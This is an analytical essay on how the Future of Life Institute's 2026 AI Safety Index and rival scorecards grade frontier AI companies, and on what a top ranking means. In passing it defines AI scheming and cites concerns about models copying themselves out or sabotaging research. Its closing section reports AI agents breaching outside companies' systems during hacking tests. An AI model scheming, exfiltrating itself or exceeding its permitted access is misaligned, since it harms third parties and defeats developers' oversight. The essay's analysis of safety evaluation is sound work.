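No company could prove from experience alone that it met this limit. Even with no failures, it would take about 300 million years of combined operation to be 95% confident that the annual risk was that low. The proof would have to come from analysing how the system works, as when engineers calculate the safety of a design from the reliability of its parts. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can check part by part.

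FLI hasn't adopted Russell's figure as a pass mark, and the low grades don't depend on it. Reviewers gave Ds and Fs because they thought the companies fell short of much weaker standards. On the 2024 scale, a strategy with a 90% chance of preventing catastrophe would presumably have earned a B, although a 10% chance of failure is far higher than Russell wants.

If a C is a pass, a company could probably pass today, at least on the Summer 2026 wording. It could publish a single official strategy, say under what conditions it would stop, explain how it would keep its own executives from misusing the technology, and attach numbers to some of its safeguards. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but it might require promises a company would rather not make, and the leading companies have recently been weakening their pause commitments. A B looks out of reach for now because it requires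 technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe, and the reviewers don't believe anyone has them.

FLI also suggested a way to avoid the problem in Winter 2025, when it said that companies should either present a credible plan for controlling AGI and superintelligence or make clear that they don't intend to build them. This is reasonable, since a company doesn't need a plan for controlling something it won't build. But FLI doesn't explain how reviewers should grade a company that takes the second option. The Summer 2026 grading sheets are based on the assumption that all the companies are aiming for AGI or superintelligence, and a reviewer who applied the scale literally would still have to give such a company an F for having no strategy, even though it would deserve a better grade.

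### Does the grade measure the company or the science?

A company could complain that it is getting a bad grade for a problem nobody has solved. The reviewers' comments partly support this. In 2024 they judged the whole field's technical research on controlling advanced AI to be "immature and inadequate". Z.ai made a similar point in its 2026 survey response, writing that the field was developing rapidly and that many uncertainties remained about the solutions. If the best researchers don't know how to control superhuman AI, even a company that did everything right would fall short of an A.

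The lack of a solution to alignment is a good explanation for why no company got an A or a B. It doesn't explain the Fs, because four of the six companies that failed had no publications in FLI's count, and none of the six had a grant programme for outside researchers. It also doesn't excuse the leaders for leaving policy decisions out of their strategies. FLI found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and the company could specify this without solving alignment.

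The state of the science is nobody's fault, but companies choose what to build. A drug company that can't show its product is safe can't sell it, even if the disease is hard to study. FLI similarly says that a company's safety strategy should grow with its ambitions and become more urgent as its timelines get shorter. On that view, a D+ means that Anthropic isn't ready to control what it is trying to build, and the fact that its competitors aren't ready either doesn't excuse it.

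The grade is much less useful as a measure of effort. A company that doubled its safety research next year might well get the same D+ if the research didn't produce a method that reviewers trusted. FLI could make it clearer what its grades measure by grading effort and readiness separately. The leaders would probably do fairly well on effort but badly on readiness.

### Would another panel have been kinder?

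Axios noted in its report on the Summer 2026 edition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. It named Russell, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal. According to FLI's biographies of the reviewers, Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI introduces none of the seven reviewers as a sceptic about extreme risk.

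FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A strong opinion can affect a grade as much as a conflict of interest can, though it isn't usually considered one. In FLI's defence, people who study a danger for a living tend to take it seriously, so a panel of specialists was always likely to lean this way. The companies' own safety teams could offer a different expert view, but they would have an obvious conflict of interest.

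The panel's leaning matters most where the evidence leaves room for judgment. Even someone unworried about extinction can see that a company has published no strategy, and the company could refute that finding by pointing to one. But it takes judgment to decide whether Google DeepMind's technical paper counts as a strategy, or whether a large research programme without a plan deserves a C or a D. Sceptics might well have been more generous on both questions.

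By a rough calculation, the choice of reviewers could easily make the difference between a D+ and a C for Anthropic in this domain. Its D+ means that its average was at least 1.3 and below 1.7. Suppose that all seven reviewers graded the domain, and that FLI had replaced three of them with sceptics who gave Anthropic a B. If the other four had kept to the old average, the new one would have been between 2.0 and 2.3, which is a C and enough to lift Anthropic's overall grade to a B-. An A would require a very different panel, and sceptics would have little reason to put Mistral or DeepSeek ahead of Anthropic.

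The same panel gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, so the reviewers aren't harsh about everything. They also have different concerns. Maharaj's published statement in Winter 2025 was about surveillance, suicide and psychosis linked to chatbots, harms that people already report. This is quite different from Russell's concern, although neither is likely to make a reviewer lenient. FLI would make the grades more persuasive if it invited one or two qualified reviewers who doubt the risk. If those reviewers also gave Ds, critics would have much less to object to.

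### What if the danger is far off?

Some companies reject the premise of the existential safety domain. In 2024, reviewers criticised Meta's leaders for repeatedly dismissing concerns about extreme risks, and in 2026 FLI made the same criticism of Mistral's leaders. Some AI researchers also doubt that current methods will lead to superhuman AI. To anyone who shares this doubt, a detailed plan for controlling such AI is a waste of effort, and a low grade for not having one is meaningless.

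Most of the companies can't credibly argue that superintelligence is too remote to plan for, because they say they are trying to build it and many expect to succeed within two to five years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2025 about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" and acknowledged that the company would have to be rigorous about the risks. The reviewers might be wrong about the danger, but they are only asking these companies to plan for what the companies themselves forecast.

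OpenAI's answers to FLI's survey suggest it doesn't regard the issue as remote. It wrote that once a model is very good at hacking, using it inside the company becomes a risk in itself. A model with a tendency to copy itself out of the company's systems, or to sabotage research, could plausibly succeed if it also had other abilities, such as working independently for long periods. Models with the hacking skills already exist. FLI reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026 and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. This removes one reason to think a model couldn't escape, though it doesn't show that Mythos has any tendency to do so.

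Mistral has a better claim to this objection than the others, since its leaders have at least been consistent in playing down the risk. But it publicly objected on different grounds, telling the news agency AFP that FLI's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that he was disappointed by the result and that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

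Mistral told Axios that businesses can build whatever safety controls they need into its open models, and that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is also a risk. The second point has some force for existential safety, because FLI itself expects a company's strategy to explain how it would prevent an extreme concentration of power.

The first point doesn't help Mistral much. Controls that customers add to a finished model don't reduce the risks that arise while Mistral is developing the model and using it internally, and customers can't add a solution that nobody has found. Neither statement contradicts the fact that Mistral has published no strategy. If its leaders think superhuman AI is a fantasy, or don't want to build it, they could take FLI's other option and say so publicly.

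## Whether other ratings show the same leader and the same low marks

Anthropic also comes first in two other ratings of how AI companies handle extreme risks, though in one it is only a point ahead of OpenAI. The top scores in these ratings are low, at 34% and 27% of the maximum. Both ratings support the index less than they seem to, because FLI uses material from each. IBM comes first in a rating of transparency.

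### The other scorecards

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave credit only for the contents of each framework, not for a company's research papers or test results.

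On the website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on actions they could take to prevent an existential catastrophe, which he worries powerful AI could cause. Unlike SaferAI, he counted research and testing as well as written policies. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the risks and the effects on society. Most of the team work at Stanford or other American universities.

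| Rating | What it measures | Scale | Pass mark | First place | Top score as share of maximum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices in six domains | 0 to 4.3, with letters from F to A+ | None | Anthropic | 62% | July 2026 |
| SaferAI paper | Commitments in safety frameworks | 0 to 100% | None | Anthropic | 34% | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions against extreme risks | 0 to 100% | None | Anthropic | 27% | July 2025 |
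| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure about models | 0 to 100 points | None | IBM | 95% | December 2025 |

The shares in the table aren't directly comparable, because the same work can earn different marks on different scales. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C for their safety frameworks, which is about half of the maximum. SaferAI gave both companies about a third for much the same policies. So Anthropic's 62% in the index doesn't mean the institute's panel thinks nearly twice as well of it as SaferAI does.

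### Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level on frameworks

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% and OpenAI 33%. Each total is the average of four equally weighted parts. Anthropic leads on risk governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) and risk treatment (which covers safeguards), while OpenAI leads on identifying and analysing risks.

A one-point lead is too small to mean much. Raising a company's score on a criterion of average weight from 25% to 50%, the next step on SaferAI's scale, would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes among the 65 criteria would be enough to bring OpenAI level with the leader. Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between those two steps isn't always sharp.

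The scores are also based on the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and FLI has since urged the company to reverse the new version's "walk-back on pause commitments". SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the order at the top may have changed.

Anthropic's best result is 49%, for risk governance. Governance also accounts for a good part of its lead in the index. Anthropic was the only company to document a position similar to an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

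G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi that FLI doesn't grade, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Any company that took SaferAI's advice would probably do well on SaferAI's criteria, even without favouritism, which is a reason not to read much into G42's third place.

Meta came fourth with 21%, a point ahead of Google DeepMind. In the index, Google DeepMind has always been well ahead of Meta, and on AI Lab Watch it had about four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. Meta describes specific threat scenarios and makes detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earn fewer marks than a firm promise, and it gets no marks for its large research programme.

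It makes sense to reward firm promises, because nobody can hold a company to a "may". But a company can then raise its score by writing a better document without changing anything else. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. SaferAI's criteria also cover whether a commitment exists rather than whether it is good, so a company could get a high mark for defining a danger threshold even if it is set far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

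### Google DeepMind leads on planning

In July 2025, Anthropic's total on AI Lab Watch was 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%. In the index, OpenAI was already second by then and Google DeepMind third.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 44% | 29% | 34% |
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 13% | 32% |
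| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Preventing misuse | 14% | 4% | 9% |
| Preparing for scheming | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| Protecting model weights and code | 3% | 5% | 0% |

Anthropic owes its first place mainly to research, testing and openness. Google DeepMind is ahead on planning for the early arrival of dangerous AI, on protecting its models from theft, and on preparing for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while working to gain power. The first and third of these are close to what FLI calls existential safety, but FLI's panels have graded Anthropic higher than Google DeepMind in that domain in three of four editions and the same in the other.

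Much of this difference probably comes from how each rater groups the evidence. FLI grades research and planning together, which helps Anthropic. If Stein-Perlman had combined research, planning and scheming into one category with equal weights, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have tied at about 29%. The separate scores are more useful to someone who wants to know which company has thought hardest about keeping control of advanced AI.

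No company scored above 8% for scheming or security, so the differences between the leaders matter much less than how low all the scores are. The security standard is extremely high, since companies must prepare to withstand top-priority operations by the world's best hackers. Companies also disclose little about their security, so some of Stein-Perlman's low scores may reflect secrecy rather than weak security.

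Stein-Perlman had doubts about his own numbers. On the site, he called his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the redesigned version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and wrote that he saw it mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot and were "much better than nothing". Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the discussion answered.

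### What full marks would mean

SaferAI describes each step on its rating scale. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely does. A score of 25% means the framework covers the subject in part, with few details, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. The remaining steps are 75%, 90% and 100%, and a score of 100% requires the "highest possible standard". Anthropic's average of 34% is closer to the 25% step than to the 50% step, although its scores on individual criteria vary.

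Each criterion also has a checklist. Under one of them, a company has to state the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyberattacks. It can describe a scenario instead of calculating a figure. Even so, every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes letter grades for seven criteria, which 21 indicators make more concrete. The grades run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), so an A is an absolute grade.

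The rubric comes with three suggested methods for applying it: surveys, audits and Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see how the others answered and can then revise their own answers. This would suit the index well because the organisers would learn where the experts still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

The proposal didn't grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues also object that broad criteria such as "robustness" don't specify which practices would meet them. They instead publish a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores. A company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage it thinks they misread, which it can't do with a letter grade from FLI's panel.

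A description of the top grade shows readers what a company falls short of, but not how large a shortfall is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Two readers could accept all their scores and still disagree about whether 34% is alarming. None of the raters has tried to settle that question, which would require saying how much risk is acceptable and showing that a company with a certain score stays below that level.

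### How much of the shortfall companies could fix now

SaferAI's paper helps estimate how far companies with low grades on the index could improve without new science. Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company copying everyone's best commitments would score 51%.

Copying other companies' commitments would nearly triple the median company's score of 18%. Anthropic would gain 17 points, about a quarter of the 66 it is missing. The rest are for things that no company has fully committed to.

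The results differ greatly between the four parts. The imaginary company would get 75% for risk governance, where the median is 20%. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit, but most haven't done so. For risk analysis, the imaginary company would get only 28%, no more than OpenAI already gets, so OpenAI has almost nothing left to copy from the others.

Some of what a company would need to score above 51% is possible today. No company scored more than 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. A company could promise tomorrow to hire outside experts to do this, even if they might not find much. Loss of control is harder to address. Most companies describe open research questions where SaferAI expects safeguards, and a firmer promise wouldn't help if nobody knows how to keep it. FLI's panels found much the same in existential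 safety.

### Transparency has a different winner

IBM ranked first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with 95 out of 100, while the average was 40. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14. FLI has never graded IBM, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's first place in FLI's index.

The ratings also differ in what they count as transparency. Anthropic earned its B+ for information sharing in FLI's latest index partly by publishing its models' instructions and intended behaviour. None of the ten indicators in that domain directly covers training data, which the Stanford team asks about in detail. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic discloses the name of its web crawler (the program that collects text from websites) and how it responds to sites that opt out. But Anthropic got no point for the indicator on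 training on user data.

A company's customers seem to matter too. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on "upstream" disclosure, which covers what goes into building a model. Perhaps business customers insist on knowing where the data came from because they could face legal trouble over it, while companies that sell chatbot subscriptions to the public have less reason to disclose it.

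A company's scores, and how open it looks, may also depend on whose questions it chooses to answer. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, among them IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers had to write the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Those six presumably had less opportunity to disclose something new. Anthropic did answer FLI's survey for the latest index.

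IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can meet nearly all of the Stanford team's criteria, so the others can't blame the scale for their low marks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* likewise concludes that the differences depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. No company has come close to 95% on the ratings of extreme risk, so it is much harder to tell whether low marks there reflect unwilling companies or an impossible standard. A high transparency score also doesn't mean that a company's models are safe, because publishing everything about a dangerous model wouldn't make it less dangerous.

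### How far agreement counts as confirmation

Three raters all putting Anthropic first would be fairly strong evidence for the order if they had worked separately, but these three did not. For its latest edition, the Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, but the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute also based its count of safety research on AI Lab Watch's list, adding newer papers and more companies. SaferAI's paper cites AI Lab Watch on xAI.

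The overlap may have gone further in Summer 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published an evidence sheet for that edition that gives each company a percentage on each criterion, and the headings and numbers match SaferAI's. If reviewers saw those percentages when they graded the companies' safety frameworks, their grades were hardly independent of SaferAI's ratings.

Ratings that use the same criteria can also make the same criticisms. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers found companies lacking independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. SaferAI criticises the same things. These criticisms may well be right, but the reviewers had received the evidence under SaferAI's headings, so they were likely to notice the gaps that SaferAI looks for.

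Anthropic's first place in the index doesn't depend on the borrowed material, though. Without the safety frameworks and existential safety domains, its letter grades in Summer 2026 average about 2.8, compared with about 2.3 for OpenAI and 2.2 for Google DeepMind. Its lead over OpenAI is larger on these four domains than on all six. SaferAI and Stein-Perlman set their own scores, so their results are some evidence that Anthropic's lead isn't just a quirk of FLI's panel. They are weaker evidence that it leads on frameworks, where SaferAI found almost no gap.

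A bigger problem is that all the raters rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. If Anthropic described its safeguards too favourably, SaferAI, Stein-Perlman and FLI could all rate it too highly.

For stronger confirmation, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information" and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors could find that Google DeepMind does more internally than it commits to in its cautious wording, or that Anthropic does less than it describes in its framework. Either finding could change the order, and rereading the same documents wouldn't reveal it.

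## What a first place does and does not tell a reader

Even if auditors confirmed every score in the index, Anthropic's first place would mean only that it scored higher than the other eight companies. Readers can't tell from the ranking whether any of the nine is safe enough, because the order could be the same whether all of them were very safe or very dangerous.

### The same order with different scores

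Suppose an inspector marks two groups of three companies out of 100, with a pass mark of 60.

| | First place | Second place | Third place | Companies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 3 |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

Every score in Group B is 40 points lower than the matching score in Group A, so the gaps between the companies are the same in both groups. Someone who hears that a company came first by ten points can't tell which group it is in. For the same reason, if every company in Group A dropped 40 points within a year, the ranking wouldn't change, although all three would have gone from a pass to a fail.

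A company's rank can also change when its own practices don't. If a new company with 95 points joined Group A, the old leader would drop to second place with the same 90 points. If the leader of Group B closed down, a company with 40 points would move up to first without improving.

A company's place in the index depends on how its score compares with the others. If every company had scored 0.33 points lower in Summer 2026, the order would have been the same, and Anthropic would have kept its C+. If FLI had left Anthropic out, OpenAI would have come first with a C. Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 in Winter 2025 to 0.87 in Summer 2026, but it rose from eighth place to sixth because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further.

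Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world" based on the index. That is a fair summary of first place, at least among the nine companies FLI graded, but "safest" can suggest that a company is safe when it may only be safer than the others.

### Anthropic's lead and its distance from a B

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes scores as well as ranks, so readers can check how far Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and how far it is from a fixed grade. The table uses a B, worth 3.0 on FLI's scale, as that grade because FLI hasn't set a pass mark.

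| Edition | Anthropic's score | Lead over second place | Distance to a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Summer 2025 | 2.64 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Winter 2025 | 2.67 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Between the first two editions, Anthropic closed more than half the gap between its score and a B, but its lead hardly changed because the second-place score rose by about as much. A reader who followed only the ranking would have seen Anthropic in first place both times and missed its biggest improvement so far, which is too large to ignore even though changes in the indicators may explain part of it.

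The lead then shrank from 0.54 to 0.36 in Winter 2025 because OpenAI gained 0.21 points while Anthropic gained 0.03. Although Anthropic leads, its distance from a B has barely changed in the year since Summer 2025.

In the last two editions, the gap between Anthropic's overall score and a B was slightly smaller than its lead over OpenAI. The lead is therefore not trivial, and the overall grade doesn't look hopeless. But Anthropic is much further behind in existential safety than its average suggests. Its D+ there means a score below 1.7, which is more than 1.3 points short of a B. That gap is over three times Anthropic's overall lead. OpenAI also got a D+, so Anthropic has little or no lead in the domain where it is furthest from a good grade.

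### Who can use the ranking

The ranking is most useful to people who have already decided to pick one of these companies and need to choose which.

A business buying an AI assistant can reasonably prefer a company in first place to one in seventh, other things being equal. However, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. A buyer worried about customer data will learn more from the evidence on user privacy than from an overall rank that also depends on whistleblowing policies. The buyer should also look at the score gaps between the companies on its shortlist. Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI deserves some weight, but a buyer choosing between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud should ignore their ranks because the two are practically tied.

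An engineer with job offers from Anthropic and Meta could use the index in a similar way. If she wants to be able to report a danger without losing her job, the governance grades are the most relevant, and Anthropic has a B there and Meta a D+. The Future of Life Institute also notes in its Summer 2026 report that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. But the ranking won't help her decide whether anyone should be building such powerful AI, because one of the nine companies will always come first.

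The company in first place may not be the best choice for a donor. Someone who wants to fund safety research in partnership with one of these companies might prefer Anthropic because it has the staff to use the money well, or Meta because it does less already, so the same sum could make more difference there. The ranking is relevant to both arguments but doesn't settle which is right.

### Who needs an absolute grade

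Legislators and regulators have to decide whether an activity is safe enough to allow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would test advanced AI models and the government could block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. The regulator would need a standard that every model could fail, because approving whichever model ranked first would mean approving one every year, however dangerous the whole group was.

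People outside the industry who could be harmed by a serious accident are in much the same position as the regulator. They didn't choose a company, so knowing which would have been the best choice doesn't help them much.

Air travel shows how the two kinds of information can work together. Airlines must meet minimum safety standards before they can carry passengers, so most people can choose a flight by price and departure time. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may be adding to his company's problems by constantly talking about AI's risks while presenting Anthropic as the company most committed to safety. An airline that advertised itself as the least likely to crash would make people wonder about flying in general, which would be reasonable if no authority had set a minimum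 standard.

Companies can also answer a question about a standard with a comparison to their competitors. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both statements could be true if the whole industry's safeguards are poor. Anthropic also mentioned its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. These are better answers because they describe what the company does. But FLI's reviewers gave the tests a C+ and criticised Anthropic for weakening the part of the policy about pausing.

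A poor absolute judgment does not prove that the ranking is wrong, either. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement criticising the company's safety branding. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. FLI's reviewers made nearly the same accusation and still put Anthropic first. An investor who agrees with the statement can also believe that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors.

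### Small differences in very large risks

One of the Summer 2026 reviewers criticised companies for "pushing their product as safer than alternatives". The Future of Life Institute calls this "safety-washing". The institute, not the reviewer, adds that the differences between companies are marginal for the largest risks. The passage doesn't name any companies. It appears in the findings on risk assessment, where a reviewer also complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for.

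The claim that the differences are marginal fits the top three companies well. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, and none had an explicit strategy for existential safety. The claim is less convincing for the field as a whole. Anthropic tests whether its models could help with biological weapons, while FLI found no sign of such tests at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, it matters a great deal whether the company finds out before releasing it.

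Even if one company is much safer than the others, that may do little to protect the public from a risk that everyone shares. Imagine that the leading company has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and that each of the other eight has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is about 34%. If the leader became perfectly safe, the total would still be about 34%. The total depends heavily on the other companies whenever there are several of them and they are less careful. Customers who choose the safest company are still exposed to the danger from the rest.

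The same example shows why a ranking might still be worth publishing. If competition for first place led all nine companies to match the leader's 1%, the total risk of catastrophe would fall from 34% to about 9%, which is still more than most people would happily accept. Competition can bring the other companies up to the leader's level, but a ranking doesn't require that level to be good enough.

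The calculation treats all the companies as equally capable, which they aren't. If only the most advanced models can cause a catastrophe, what the leading developers do matters much more than what Mistral does. The order among the top three would then matter more than it does with the invented numbers.

### How people use comparisons and standards

FLI prints the scores next to the ranks, so careful readers could use both. Research on similar information suggests that many people will give too much weight to the ranks, although the evidence is mixed.

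The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people compare themselves with others only when they have no objective standard. William Klein tested this idea in *Objective Standards Are Not Enough* (1997). In one experiment, he gave students a test of aesthetic judgment, then told them that they had got either 40% or 60% right and that this was either above or below average. The students then chose whether to try to win a prize by making more such judgments or by playing a game of chance. Their choices and their opinions of their ability depended more on how they compared with the average than on their own percentage, even though nobody was competing with them and only the percentage should have mattered.

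According to the reference article *Social Comparison Processes*, relative standing generally influences people more than objective information does, unless the objective information is very desirable. If that applies to companies as well as to people's views of themselves, it is a bad sign for the index. Anthropic and its admirers also have a reason to remember the first place rather than the C+, because only the rank is good news for the company.

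But Klein and Don Moore later found something different in *Use of Absolute and Comparative Performance Feedback in Absolute and Comparative Judgments and Decisions* (2008). They told some students that they had answered 20% or 80% of the questions on a practice test correctly, and told some that they had done better than 23% or 77% of the other students. The students then bet on whether they would get more than half of the answers right in the next test, and separately on whether they would beat more than half of the other students. This time the percentage correct had a stronger effect on how satisfied the students were. Information about the other students had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the first bet, which depended on a fixed standard.

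One possible reason for the different results is that 20% and 80% are much easier to interpret than 40% and 60%. Someone who got 80% right hardly needs to know the average before betting that they will get more than half. The students in the second study also knew the pass mark for their bet. FLI's readers see a middling score, 2.66, on an unfamiliar scale with no pass mark, so they are more likely to rely on the ranking. Some readers would probably want the comparison even if the score were easy to interpret. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* notes that people may be interested in a comparison even when they have enough information to assess a result.

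Christopher Hsee's research helps explain why a score looks different in a table than by itself. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), he described two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries had little influence until they saw both dictionaries.

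The index score of 2.66 is like the number of entries, since hardly anyone can tell whether it is good without seeing other scores. The letter grade is more like the torn cover, because anyone who has been to an American school knows that a C+ is mediocre. By this reasoning, a reader who saw only Anthropic's C+ would be less impressed than one who saw it above eight lower grades. This is a prediction from Hsee's theory, which he didn't test on grades for companies.

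People also respond to rankings when the stakes are higher than in these experiments. In *Reacting to Rankings* (2009), Devin Pope studied the rankings of America's best hospitals in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. He compared changes in the hospitals' ranks with the number of patients that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid for. The magazine published a numerical quality score next to each rank, so Pope could separate the effect of the rank from that of the score. Hospitals that moved up attracted significantly more patients. For the average hospital, shifts in rank changed the number of non-emergency patients by about 5% from one year to the next.

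Patients have good reason to use a ranking, because they must choose a hospital. Worryingly, they responded to the rank itself even when the score was printed beside it. If readers of the index do the same, they will treat fifth-placed Z.ai as better than sixth-placed Alibaba Cloud, even though FLI publishes the scores and they differ by only 0.01 points.

None of these researchers asked people to decide whether a whole industry was safe enough. FLI could test this cheaply before its next edition. It could tell one group of people that Anthropic came first, another that it got a C+ and a third both, then ask all three whether the company should be allowed to release a more powerful model without outside approval. If the third group answered like the first, printing the grade next to the rank would not be enough.

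### Whether companies with higher ranks have fewer incidents

A ranking would be more useful if it predicted which companies were likely to cause harm. A test came between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had reached computer systems outside their own company. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

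These four companies have the top four places in the Summer 2026 index. Counting incidents is not enough to conclude that FLI ranked the companies in reverse order.

Part of the problem is that a company running millions of agents on difficult hacking tests has far more opportunities for an accident than one running a few weak chatbots. Airline safety statistics allow for this by counting accidents per million flights. A fair comparison for AI agents would need something like break-ins per million hours of work, adjusted for the agents' capabilities and access. A company with four break-ins in ten million hours would have a better record than one with a single break-in in one million. Companies don't publish enough about their internal use of agents for outsiders to calculate this rate.

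Disclosure is an even bigger problem, because the public only knows about incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The attack by OpenAI's agents became public partly because the victim, the AI model host Hugging Face, was able to detect it, whereas a smaller victim might never have noticed. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. If the five lower-ranked companies reported nothing similar, they could have had no incidents, missed them or kept quiet about them.

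Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. Some of this had probably happened by 3 June, when FLI stopped collecting evidence, but Anthropic didn't disclose it until 30 July, so reviewers graded the company without knowing about it. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have kept its lead if reviewers had known, especially as they might also have heard about incidents at its competitors.

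The incidents fit the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) criticism of the whole industry better than they fit its ranking. Before any of them became public, FLI had warned that companies weren't giving enough attention to the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI, the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test, which isn't ordinary internal use, but there too the danger came from a model the company was still running for its own purposes. Readers who focused on the low grades would have been less surprised by the incidents than readers who relied on the ranking.

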